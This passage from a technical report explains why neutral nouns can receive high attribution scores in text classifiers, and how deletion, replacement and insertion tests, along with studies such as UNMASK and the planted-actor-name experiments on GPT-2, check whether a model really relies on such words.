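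| Baseline | Share of baseline texts with "Pyrex" | Score of "Pyrex" |
|---|---|---|
| An empty text | 0% | 0.89 |
| All reviews | 5% | 0.84 |
| Glassware reviews | 10% | 0.80 |
| Reviews that all contain "Pyrex" | 100% | 0 |

Every row uses the same model, and deleting "Pyrex" always lowers the log-odds by 0.89, so the model's dependence on the word doesn't change. The score of zero in the last row means only that the review doesn't differ from the baseline in this respect.

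The first three scores are close together because the brand is rare even in glassware reviews. The choice of baseline matters much more for common topic words. If 60% of film reviews contain "film", a comparison with other film reviews removes 60% of the word's score, while a comparison with an empty text leaves all of it. Topic words therefore rank higher with an empty baseline than with a baseline of texts on the same topic. Neither baseline is wrong, but someone who wants to find out whether the classifier relies on topic words should not use one that already contains them.

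A narrower comparison replaces "Pyrex" in the review with a rival brand. If the classifier's weight for the rival were 0.70, the output would differ by only 0.19, so most of the score of "Pyrex" would come from its being a glassware word.

#### Filling in the missing words

Shapley values depend on what replaces a missing word, and software does not always make this choice clear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes an interventional version from a conditional one. The interventional version replaces missing words with baseline values. The conditional version averages the model's output over texts that contain the known words, so a word also gets credit for the information it carries about other words.

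The regression with an input for the product group shows how much this can matter. Its output is $-0.85 + 1.69g$, where $g$ is 1 for glassware and 0 for appliances, and its weight for "Pyrex" is zero. The average output over all reviews is zero. A review that contains "Pyrex" must be about glassware, so knowing only that the word is present raises the expected output to 0.85. Knowing only the product group has the same effect, and knowing both adds nothing. Whichever is added first gets the full 0.85, so each gets about 0.42 when averaged over the two orders. The conditional version therefore gives "Pyrex" a sizeable score even though the word has no effect on the model's output, while the interventional version gives it zero.

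Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about whether to use the conditional or the interventional version. Critics of the conditional version argue that it confuses association with causation, while its defenders object that replacing inputs independently produces combinations that never occur in the data. The interventional version is better for finding out whether a classifier depends on a noun, because it always gives a score of zero to a word that the model doesn't use.

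### Baselines for neural networks

A neural network has no obvious equivalent of a word count of zero. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the usual substitutes for each word's embedding: a vector of zeros, the average embedding, or the embedding of a special token such as the mask token, which replaces hidden words during pretraining. Another common choice is the padding token, which fills out short texts.

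Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zeros because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that a vector of zeros could lie very close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning. A mask-token baseline should be about equally close to every word, because the token has replaced random words throughout training. The choice of baseline matters for neutral nouns because the distance $x - x'$ between the word and the baseline enters the score directly. If the baseline lies near "Pyrex" and far from "thermometer", "thermometer" can score higher for that reason alone.

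A good baseline should also produce a neutral output. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output for sequences made up only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens:

| Length in tokens | Output with mask tokens | Output with padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 |

Completeness requires the word scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. A baseline of 100 padding tokens has an output of 1.12, so the scores must add up to the output for the text minus 1.12. Neutral words can receive part of that difference. The mask token is clearly a better baseline than the padding token for texts of 25 tokens or more, but neither is neutral for very short texts.

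Following a straight line between two embeddings is a further weakness, since most points on the line don't correspond to any word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant, discretized integrated gradients, that follows a curved path for this reason.

Choosing a baseline is even harder for prompted language models. Most are autoregressive, meaning they were trained to predict the next token, and their training included no mask tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper's own model was trained with mask tokens, so it can use them as a baseline. For the others, a real word of the same kind is a safer comparison.

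### Credit from combinations

Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews lowers the log-odds by 2 when "small" and "portions" occur together, and neither word has any effect without the other. The Shapley value of "portions" is its average effect over all orders in which the words can be added to the input. Adding "portions" changes nothing in the half of these orders where it comes before "small", and lowers the output by 2 in the half where it comes after. Its Shapley value is therefore −1, and "small" also gets −1.

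Sarpong and Commey discuss the same situation with the function $x_1 x_2$, which gives this example when multiplied by −2. Other methods divide the credit as follows.

| Method | "small" | "portions" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, empty baseline | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| LIME, long text and wide bandwidth | about −1 | about −1 | about −2 |
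| Gradient times input | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Deleting one word at a time | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline already contains "small" | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Gradient times input and single deletions count the effect twice, since removing either word removes all of it. The last row again shows the influence of the baseline, because when "small" is already there, the whole effect is attributed to "portions".

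These scores alone don't show whether the classifier has learned "portions" as a shortcut for a negative label. A classifier with a separate weight of −1 for each word would produce the same Shapley values as one that responds only to the two words together. Deleting "small" distinguishes the two cases, because the output is then −1 if "portions" has its own weight and zero if the words work only as a pair.

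Comparing a noun's scores across several texts can also reveal that they come from its combination with other words. If the same classifier raises the log-odds by 2 for "generous portions", the noun gets +1 in those reviews and −1 in reviews with "small portions". Its average score over a balanced set is near zero, but its average absolute score is 1, which could put "portions" near the top of a ranking by that measure.

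Some methods assign credit to pairs of words. The Shapley-Taylor interaction index extends Shapley values to groups of words. When it is set to include pairs, it gives the whole −2 to the pair and nothing to either word. Software such as shapiq can calculate pairwise scores. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so pairwise scoring is more practical for a sentence than for a long review.

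Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with input values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it alone limits the output along the line from the baseline to the inputs, whereas Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

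### Suppressors

A word can get a large score without any association with the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from two features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The label is $z$, which is 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is noise that has nothing to do with it. A model that sees only $x_2$ can do no better than chance. A model that sees only $x_1$ does better, but the noise causes errors. Subtracting one from the other removes the noise completely:

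$$x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z$$

The best linear model therefore has a weight of 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The second feature is a suppressor: it improves the prediction only by cancelling noise in the first. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual form of Shapley values all follow the model's weights, so they all give it a score. (The paper prints the scores from integrated gradients with squared inputs, apparently by mistake. For a linear model they are weight times distance from the baseline, as above.)

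The same thing can happen with words. Suppose every positive review in a set uses "great" once as praise, no negative review does, and some reviews also mention Great Britain, equally often among positive and negative ones. A bag-of-words model that ignores capital letters counts both uses of "great" as the same word, but it can subtract the count of "Britain" from the count of "great".

| Review | Count of "great" | Count of "Britain" | Difference |
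|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no mention of Great Britain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Positive, mentions Great Britain | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, no mention of Great Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, mentions Great Britain | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference identifies every positive review. "Britain" gets a weight of −1, so an explanation of any review that contains the word shows it as negative. Mentioning Great Britain doesn't change the classifier's prediction, but a reader of the explanation would naturally conclude that the classifier penalises films about Britain.

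A suppressor can easily look like a shortcut in a replacement test. If "France" has no weight, replacing "Britain" with it raises the output by 1 in every review, and a shortcut would produce the same kind of consistent shift. Two other checks show that "Britain" is not a shortcut. Deleting the whole phrase "Great Britain" leaves the output unchanged, and the share of positive labels is the same with and without the word. Wilming and colleagues also recommend calculating the covariance between a feature and the model's output, which takes the data into account. For "Britain" this covariance is zero, because the output equals the label and the label is unrelated to the country.

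The size of the score doesn't show whether a feature is informative or a suppressor. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) let the noise enter the two features with different strengths, $d_1$ in the first and $d_2$ in the second. The suppressor's weight is then $d_1/d_2$ times as large as that of the informative feature, so it is the larger of the two when $d_1$ exceeds $d_2$. In their example, the normal level of a blood marker differs between men and women, so a model needs the patient's sex to interpret the marker, even if the disease is equally common in both.

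Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their version of the two-feature model, the formula contains the suppressor, but the output is statistically independent of it. If the two features were unrelated, the same weights would mean that each contributes its own evidence about the label. Weights and attribution scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

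These analyses use artificial numbers and images, and nobody has counted how many high-scoring nouns in sentiment classifiers are suppressors. Suppressors are probably more common in bag-of-words models, because a transformer can learn from context that the "great" in "Great Britain" is not praise.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer that many people read as scores. Each attention head, a component of the network, gives every token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a small sentiment classifier with a single layer. With one head, its output is

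$$f(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t \, W v_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention on token $t$, the value vector $v_t$ holds the information that the token passes on, and $W$ is the final layer. The attention is only one factor in each term. If $W v_t$ is zero, the final layer discards whatever the token passed on, however high its attention.

For example, suppose "Pyrex" has an attention weight of 0.6 and $Wv_t = 0$, "dull" has an attention weight of 0.1 and $Wv_t = -5$, and the other words contribute nothing. The output is −0.5, which comes entirely from "dull", although "Pyrex" has six times as much attention. Replacing "Pyrex" with another word that has the same attention weight and a zero contribution doesn't change the output. Deleting "Pyrex" changes it indirectly, because the remaining weights must again add up to 1. The weight on "dull" rises to 0.25 and the output falls to −1.25, so the attention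 on "Pyrex" had been reducing the effect of "dull".

Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show which label a word supports. In a review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an example, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but no other method did. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative.

In larger networks, Sundararajan and colleagues note, information can also reach the output by routes other than attention. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which attention correlated only weakly with gradient-based scores, and others in which researchers had to remove many high-attention words from Yelp and IMDB reviews before the classifier's prediction changed. Words with the highest attention still generally had more influence than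 those with the lowest. High attention on a neutral noun is therefore a reason to test the noun, but weak evidence that the classifier depends on it.

### Word pieces and rare words

BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, so a brand name may become two or three tokens with separate scores. Adding the scores gives a sensible total if they have signs, but many methods report only magnitudes, and their sum can be far too large. For example, scores of +0.4 and −0.4 cancel out, but their magnitudes add up to 0.8. This error is most likely to inflate the scores of long and unusual names.

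A ranked list of tokens is hard to read if word fragments aren't joined back into words. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) ranked tokens from film-review sentences by their average attribution magnitude under four methods, and fragments such as "ka", "ni" and "el" appeared among the lowest five. A fragment's average mixes scores from all the words that contain it, so it is little help in understanding any one of them. A neutral noun's rank can also depend on the method. "Thriller" was among the top five under layerwise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network layer by layer, but not under either gradient method. An attention-based method ranked "in" second.

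LIME deletes whole words, so it doesn't have to add up scores for pieces of a word. But it deletes every occurrence of a word at once and gives them one joint score, whereas gradient methods score each occurrence separately. A noun that appears four times can therefore look much more important under LIME.

Rare words can get high scores because of how the classifier represents text. Many regressions replace word counts with TF-IDF values, which multiply each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, the factor for a word that occurs in $N_j$ of $N$ texts is

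$$\ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

and a further step scales the values for each text to a standard length. In a set of 10,000 reviews, the factor is about 2.2 for a word in 3,000 reviews, 4.0 for "Pyrex", which occurs in 500, and 7.8 for a word in ten. With equal weights and counts, the rarest of these words would score about three and a half times as high as the most common one. LIME's score for such a model is approximately 1.36 times the word's weight times its TF-IDF value. This is a faithful result, since the classifier really does multiply the weight by that value.

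The ranking of words across a whole dataset also depends on whether it uses each word's average score or its total. "Pyrex", with a score of 0.89 in 500 reviews, has a total of 445. A rarer word with a score of 2 in five reviews ranks above "Pyrex" by average but far below it by total, with only 10.

### Causes, patterns and checks

The table brings together the ways in which a neutral noun can get a high score.

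| Cause | Typical pattern | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier learned a word-label association | The score has the same sign in most texts | Replace the word in many texts and compare label shares with and without it: the output shifts consistently and the word is associated with the label |
| The word acts in combination | The size or sign of the score changes with the neighbouring words | Delete each word alone, then both: the noun has no effect without its partner |
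| The word is a suppressor | The score often has the opposite sign to that of a related word | Compare label shares and delete the whole phrase: there is no association, and the output barely moves |
| The baseline favours the word | The score changes greatly with another baseline | Recalculate with a second baseline and look at the model's output for each baseline alone |
| Conditional Shapley values share credit among associated words | Words on the same topic get similar scores, even with zero weight | Recalculate with the interventional version, or replace the word: the output does not move |
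| The score is an attention weight | The word ranks high, and no score is negative | Replace the word with one of the same kind: the output hardly moves |
| The method adds up magnitudes of word pieces | Long or unusual names rank high | Add up signed scores instead: the total shrinks |
| The word is rare | The word has a high average score but occurs in few texts | Count the texts and check whether the model uses TF-IDF values |

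## Testing whether the classifier depends on the word

A high attribution score for "Pyrex" is a reason to measure the classifier's dependence on the word. For $n$ texts $x_i$ and copies $x_i'$ that differ only in that word, the average shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i) - f(x_i')\big]$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output for the positive label. Log-odds work better here than probabilities, which hardly move when they are already close to 0 or 1. It also helps to count the texts whose label changes, since many users of a classifier see only the label.

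Deleting the word is the easiest edit. Replacing it gives cleaner texts but requires choosing a substitute. Inserting it into texts with the opposite label shows whether it can cause errors. Comparing error rates needs no editing, but the result is the hardest to interpret.

### Deleting or masking the word

Deleting the word shows exactly how much a bag-of-words classifier depends on it. The result is less clear with BERT, because deletion can leave a sentence that no reviewer would write, such as "my cracked in the oven", and the broken grammar may cause part of the shift in output. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the sentence's structure, but that token appears in pretraining and not in fine-tuning on ordinary reviews. Deleting other neutral nouns from the same reviews provides a control. If the output moves about as much when "lid" or "kitchen" is deleted, the shift for "Pyrex"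 is weak evidence that the classifier depends on that word in particular.

With a prompted language model, the tester can leave a company's name out of the prompt. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, tested seven models this way, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models rated passages from Japanese companies' earnings reports from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). One prompt named the company and the other did not. The company-specific bias is the rating with the name minus the rating without it. The researchers omitted the name instead of swapping it because a company name has no natural counterpart, as "he" has in "she". Their measure therefore includes any effect of mentioning a company, and one company's score means little unless it is compared with others.

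Masking can also remove information that a careful reader would use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs are bad news at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. If a mask hides the firm's name and the number, the two announcements look identical.

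Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini estimate the risk of a credit downgrade from transcripts of earnings calls, both in their original form and with company names, people, places, dates and figures masked. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. The estimates predicted downgrades less well when the transcripts were masked. About 41% of the decline came from evidence that had disappeared or that the model no longer picked out, and the other 59% came from passages that the model still cited but judged differently. A deletion test can have the same problem, since part of the change in the classifier's output may come from a new reading of the remaining words. The effect should be much smaller when only one brand name is deleted.

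Masking a word can also leave much of its information in the surrounding text. Wu and colleagues cite research in which language models often identified a masked company from its context. In a kitchen review, "casserole" and "oven-safe" would similarly convey much of what "Pyrex" does, so a small change in the prediction after deleting "Pyrex" does not show that the classifier makes no use of the product type.

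### Replacing the word

Replacement keeps the sentence intact, but it measures the difference between two words, so the choice of substitute can determine the result. In the bag-of-words classifier with a weight of 0.89 for "Pyrex", the edits might produce the following shifts. The other weights are invented.

| Edit | Weight of the new word | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "Pyrex" | none | 0.89 |
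| Replace it with a rival glassware brand | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Replace it with a toaster brand | −0.70 | 1.59 |

Someone who tried only the rival brand would conclude that the classifier hardly depends on the name, because the swap leaves the glassware signal in place. This is the main mistake to avoid in replacement tests. A swap within the category can show whether the classifier treats two brands equally, but not whether it treats a whole product group as a sign of positive sentiment.

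Replacing a word with a similar one can also hide a neural network's dependence on it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with countries and cities, BERT learned to use the category rather than particular names. Replacing one country with another in such a review should therefore barely change BERT's output, while replacing the country with a city would reveal the dependence.

Replacing the noun with one from another product category may make the review contradict itself. For example, "toaster" doesn't fit a review that describes baking a lasagne in the product. These swaps work best in reviews that say little about how the product is used. A general word such as "dish" or "product" is a good additional substitute.

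An odd substitute word can itself change the classifier's score. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) hid company names in news headlines by replacing them with "Blahblahblah". A language model could well treat that as mockery, or as a sign that the headline is not serious. Rare names are less extreme, but they may break into unusual word pieces or carry associations from pretraining that the tester doesn't know about. Replacing a different neutral noun in the review with the same odd word shows how much of the shift the odd word causes by itself.

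#### Many substitutes at once

Using many substitutes reduces the influence of any single one. Elbouanani and colleagues took this furthest, with 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and about 1,000 sentences for each task. For name $e$ in sentence $j$, they calculated

$$\delta(e, j) = \frac{s(e, j) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $s(e,j)$ is the model's expected score for the sentence with that name, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all the names. Averaging $\delta$ over the sentences gives the name's bias score. Google had the highest score of any company, +0.82, and Coca-Cola had +0.64. TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, had −0.28.

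The sentences were artificial, so Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the measurement on real news sentences, tweets and fact-checking statements, swapping the names in the same way. For two versions of Llama 3 70B, the scores from real and artificial sentences correlated at between 0.74 and 0.98. Short artificial sentences therefore seem good enough for comparing names, although a longer review contains more evidence that could outweigh a name.

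Dividing by $\sigma_j$ removes the scale, so a score of +0.82 does not show how many probability points the name adds. Even if every name changed the output by a hundredth or less, the top one would still get a high score. Subtracting $\mu_j$ removes any effect the names share, which is the category trap again. If every company name made a text look more positive by the same amount, the scores would not change. To measure the category's effect, a tester needs a second set of copies with substitutes from outside the category.

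The effect of a name also varies with the question. Financial companies scored above average when the question was about the quality of products and services, and below average when it was about whether a company had broken regulations. A test of "Pyrex" should therefore use the same task and, for a prompted model, the same prompt as the real application.

### Inserting the word into texts of the opposite label

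In the pooled dataset, only 150 negative reviews mention "Pyrex", while 4,850 do not. In an insertion test, the tester adds the word to reviews in the larger group, for example by changing "the dish" to "the Pyrex dish", and counts how many predictions change from negative to positive. If a word is associated with negative labels, the tester instead adds it to positive reviews and counts changes from positive to negative.

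Whether the label changes depends on the rest of the text. If "Pyrex" has a weight of 0.89, adding it to a mildly negative review with log-odds of −0.5 makes the review positive at +0.39, but a scathing review at −3 only moves to −2.11. Testing only long, furious reviews would therefore make the word look harmless. It is better to include short or mixed reviews and report the average shift along with the number of changed labels.

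Adding a word lengthens the text and may change its emphasis. Inserting a different neutral word, such as "glass", in the same place controls for this. The control word should not be another brand of glassware, for the same reason as in a replacement test.

### Comparing error rates where the association misleads

Unedited texts can also provide evidence. If the classifier relies on "Pyrex", it should mislabel negative reviews as positive more often when they contain the word than when they don't. Ravuru and Srivastava use this comparison, with a one-sided test at the 1% level, as a preliminary screen in UNMASK, their method for finding and testing shortcuts, published in August 2026.

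Suppose the classifier mislabels 30 of the 150 negative reviews that mention "Pyrex", or 20%, and 485 of the 4,850 other negative reviews, or 10%. The difference is about four standard errors, well beyond chance. But if 243 of those 485 errors occur among the 1,350 other negative glassware reviews, the error rate for negative glassware reviews is 18% without the word and 20% with it, a difference of only 0.6 standard errors. The classifier is then less accurate on negative glassware reviews in general, and the word "Pyrex" adds little or nothing to the error rate.

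Negative glassware reviews, like the IMDB reviews that discuss music, may just be harder to classify, and error rates can't distinguish this from a dependence on glassware words. All ten features in UNMASK's main experiment passed this error-rate screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, but edits to the texts failed to confirm one of them for BERT and four for RoBERTa. An elevated error rate is therefore a good reason to edit some texts, but the edits are still needed to confirm that the classifier depends on the word.

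### UNMASK

UNMASK automates the whole sequence. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might predict a label, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. It produced 625 candidates for the collection of sentence pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty programs and near-duplicates. They tested the remaining patterns for association with a label on one part of a 5,000-example sample and again on the rest, then kept the ten best.

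The measure of association is the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For "Pyrex" in the pooled dataset,

$$\text{OR} = \frac{350/150}{4650/4850} \approx 2.4$$

The word's weight, 0.89, is the natural logarithm of this odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 10 would give a weight of 2.3.

For each feature that passes the error-rate screen, GPT-4o makes a small edit to remove the feature without changing the correct label. The program checks that the feature is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. A person who reviewed 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the label. UNMASK then measures how far the probability of the associated label falls. It counts a feature as used if the average fall is more than three percentage points and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

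#### Association without use

A feature can be associated with a label without the classifier using it. The clearest evidence is a feature that combines a word like "there" or "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. It has an odds ratio of 5.4 for contradiction. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by about seven points but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. Both models had the same training data and received the same edited texts, so the difference must come from the models.

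The feature with an odds ratio of 10 requires "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. It failed the test for both models, but this is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that the models do not use it. The average fall was 7.4 points, about the same as for some features that passed. With only 27 usable pairs of texts, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

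The same calculation gives the number of texts that a test of "Pyrex" would need. Let $d$ be the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across texts. To detect the shift with 80% probability at the 5% level, the number of pairs should be about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

The strongest association in UNMASK had a $d$ of 0.316, which requires about 80 pairs. Testing at the stricter 1% level replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and requires nearly 120. If the available reviews contain the noun only 20 or 30 times, inserting it into other reviews is probably the better test.

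#### Why the sentiment result does not clear domain nouns

Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 sentiment features on BERT, and none passed. Five came from SST-2 and eight from IMDB, both collections of film reviews. In each collection, the odds ratio averaged about 5 over all the selected features. The probability fell by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB.

Sentiment classifiers may still use shortcuts despite this result. Nearly all the features were lists of opinion words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", and a classifier that depends heavily on praise would give almost the same output when an edit expresses the same praise in another way. This is another case of the category trap, and it explains the result better than *UNMASK*'s suggestion that the models had learned to ignore these words. The test also used only one model type and one training run.

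Ravuru and Srivastava list topic bias among the shortcuts that their method, UNMASK, can't find, because a topic is hard to express as a simple program. A single noun is easier, since one line of code can check for "Spielberg". But UNMASK selected no such noun as a feature for the film reviews, and its selection favours patterns that cover many texts. Even if it had selected one, changing "Spielberg" to "the director" would leave the topic unchanged.

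Their experiment on toxic online comments is closer to the case of domain nouns, because several of the ten features were names of religious, ethnic or other groups, which are not insults in themselves. All ten passed for both models, and removing religious terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points. That figure is an upper limit on the effect of the religious terms alone, because the edits removed several features together when a comment contained more than one. In a stricter test that removed one feature and kept the others, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.

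### Actor names planted in film reviews

The best evidence on names in sentiment classification comes from an experiment with a known shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) built a dataset called ActorCorr from the IMDB reviews. They used software to find actors' names in each review so that they could replace them with other actors' names. To keep the sentences natural, they chose replacements of the same gender and also changed later mentions by surname. They cut each review to two sentences, around a name where possible.

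They then arbitrarily chose one "good" actor, who appeared only in positive training reviews, and one "bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. The labels have nothing to do with acting ability. The four pairs were Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, Meryl Streep and Kristen Stewart, Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, and Cate Blanchett and Megan Fox. For each pair, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. They tested it on about 10,000 reviews, showing each one with its original actor, with the "good" actor and with the "bad" one. The table gives the average accuracy over the four pairs.

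| Review | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When only the actor's name in each review was changed, the classifier got nearly half the positive reviews wrong with a "bad" actor's name and two thirds of the negative reviews wrong with a "good" actor's name. Eshuijs and colleagues use the average loss of accuracy in these two cases, 33 points, as their main measure. When the name matched the label, accuracy was far higher than with the original names.

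#### How few reviews it takes

For the results above, the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. (*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* also gives this setting as 0.03%, but its count of 72 reviews corresponds to 0.3%.) Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the training at other frequencies. These are the average accuracies on negative reviews, calculated from their results for each pair.

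| Training reviews with the planted name | Original actor | "Good" actor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| 0.03% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| 0.3% | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| 1% | 76.8% | 3.6% |

At 1%, about 250 reviews, the name almost completely overrides the text. At 0.1%, about 25 reviews, the effect varies widely between actors. Accuracy fell by about 15 points with Morgan Freeman and Cate Blanchett, but by less than one point with Meryl Streep and Tom Hanks. A passing test for one noun is therefore weak evidence about another noun with the same frequency and association.

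The association between the actors' names and sentiment must come almost entirely from the fine-tuning data, because the average effect is less than a point at the lowest frequency, 0.01%, or two or three reviews. GPT-2's pretraining data included text about these actors, so the model may have associated Tom Hanks with praise before fine-tuning. If that explained the results, his name would have an effect even when it hardly appears in the training set.

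Few real names appear only in reviews with one label. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore varied the purity, the share of an actor's training reviews that have the associated label. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the name was associated with the wrong label, at a purity of 80% and with the name in 0.1% of the training set. "Pyrex" in the pooled dataset has a lower purity of 70% but appears in 5% of the reviews, fifty times as often. The size of the effect for such a word is hard to predict, because the experiment didn't cover that combination and full reviews contain more opinion words than two sentences do.

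### From the name to the label inside GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the name affects the label inside the network. Each layer of GPT-2 contains attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's, and an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. All of them add their outputs to a running vector for each position, and the verdict depends on the final vector at the last position. Because the contributions simply add up, it is possible to calculate how strongly any component's output $z$ favours one label directly:

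$$\text{LD}(z) = z \cdot (w_{\text{negative}} - w_{\text{positive}})$$

Here the two vectors $w$ are the ones that GPT-2 uses to score the two labels. A value above zero favours the negative label.

To find the components responsible, the team used path patching, which works like a replacement test inside the network. It takes three runs:

1. Run the classifier on a positive review with the "bad" actor's name.
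2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens, and store every component's output.
3. Run it on the first version again, but replace one component's output with the stored one, and only on its way to a chosen later component or to the final verdict.

If the difference between the two labels' scores changes a lot in the third run, much of the name's effect comes through that route. A random name of equal length is a good substitute because it keeps every other word in the same position.

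A few attention heads in the last two layers had by far the largest direct effect on the verdict. They attended more to the planted names than to random ones, and their output favoured the associated label. The MLPs had almost no direct effect, but when the team patched the paths into those heads, the first-layer MLP had the largest effect. The early MLP probably adds stored information to the representation of the name, which the late heads then use to favour a label.

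GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its representation of a name contains no information about the words that follow. In "Excitedly I begin watching the movie starring Morgan Freeman but I dozed off immediately", an example from the paper, the heads can pick up a positive signal at the actor's name that doesn't reflect the second half of the sentence. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision. The later words can still affect the prediction by other routes, but they have to outweigh the signal from the name.

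To check how much of the effect this circuit explains, they ran the reviews with random names but copied in the circuit's activity from the runs with the "bad" actor. In positive reviews, the "bad" name had lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the circuit alone lowered it by 11, about 57% of the effect. In negative reviews, where the "bad" name helps, the circuit reproduced 69% of the gain. A substantial part of the effect therefore comes from outside this circuit.

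Switching off the late heads gave a stronger result. In one trained model, accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on positive reviews with the "bad" actor, and from 32% to 62% on negative reviews with the "good" actor. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The average loss from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6. Most of the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the "good" actor, where accuracy was still 11 points below normal.

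These heads were easy to find because the shortcut was strong. When the planted names were rarer in the training data, the effect was spread over more components, and at the lowest frequencies the most important head no longer distinguished the planted names from random ones. Tracing a circuit requires access to the model's internal activity, which providers of commercial language models don't usually offer. For most purposes, replacing the name in the text is enough, and the circuit is mainly useful for confirming the result and designing a repair. Eshuijs and colleagues also used the circuit to develop an attribution method called Head-based Token Attribution.

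### Larger language models

Larger models can learn planted words too. Besides BERT, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on restaurant and business reviews in which "honestly", or the choice between a country and a city, was associated with the star rating. The table shows macro F1 scores on test reviews that keep this association and on test reviews that reverse it. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each rating, then averages the results over the five ratings.

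| Model | "Honestly", same | "Honestly", reversed | Country or city, same | Country or city, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The Llama models mostly relied less on the shortcuts than BERT did, but size alone did not prevent this reliance. Llama 2 13B had the largest drop for "honestly", though the drop wasn't statistically significant, which suggests that the training runs differed widely. Whether a review named a country or a city had almost no effect on Llama 3, so the category trap would matter less when testing Llama 3 than when testing BERT.

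A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on the reviews, but it can still have associations from its earlier training. Among the sixteen models that Elbouanani and colleagues tested, those with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, showed smaller name effects than the base versions. Larger models showed somewhat bigger effects than smaller ones. Adding examples to the prompt or asking for numeric labels instead of words made the effects slightly larger but did not change their direction. Rewording the prompt is therefore unlikely to remove a model's dependence on a word.

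#### Neutral texts that models label as positive or negative

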